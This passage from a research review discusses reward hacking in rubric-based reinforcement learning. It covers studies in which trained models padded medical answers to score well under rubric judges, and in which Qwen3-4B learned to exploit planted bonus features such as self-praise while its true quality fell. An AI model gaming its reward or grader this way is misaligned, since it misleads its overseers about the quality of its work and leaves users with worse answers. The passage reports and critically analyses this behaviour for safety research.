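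A different failure occurred even with the strong judge. On medical questions, panel models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so adding material raised the score even when some of it was wrong.

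Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how well the panel models and the training judges agreed with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 judgements per field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for accepted and rejected criteria. The panel models scored 79.4 to 81.3, the strong training judge 80.1 to 80.2 and the weak one 74.5 to 76.3.

By this measure, the panel is no more accurate than the strong judge, so it may have wrongly rejected some criteria. The rise under the weak judge is harder to attribute to panel error. Results on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, support this finding. The model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge kept its gain. However, GPT-4.1 applied those criteria, so this evidence does not come entirely from human judgement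 either.

The expert check also used different rubrics, and its answers came from GPT-4 models that had not been optimised for either judge. The weak and strong judges were only 4 to 6 points apart on those fixed answers, which gave little indication of how much the results of training on them would differ. The experts judged single criteria, so their ratings do not validate the panel's overall preference for the untrained model's answers.

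In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a known error to the reward so that they could observe it. They trained Qwen3-4B on an LLM judge's score between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The score without the bonus served as the reference. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the reference score levelled off or fell while the reward kept rising. On HealthBench, training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

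The model exploited some features much sooner than others. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of a feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Features about equally common in both, with odds ratios of 0.91 to 1.09, led to exploitation between steps 68 and 116, while features rarer in successful answers, with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, took until steps 460 to 478. This complicates Xie and colleagues' rule of measuring the correlation before training. A bonus for a feature that good answers also contain lowers the initial correlation less than a bonus for a feature more common in bad answers, yet in these six runs the model exploited the former sooner.

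Two of Wang and colleagues' team checked the reference score by hand on answers from 24 training steps, and their ratings differed from it by 0.095 on average. Unlike the expert check by Mahmoud and colleagues, this one used answers from the training runs. But Wang and colleagues report only the absolute error, which would be the same whether the reference judge was too strict early on or too generous to the optimised answers. The average error is also about as large as the gap of 0.08 to 0.12 between reward and reference that they use to date the start of exploitation. Reporting the signed error separately for early and late steps would show whether the reference judge had also become more generous.
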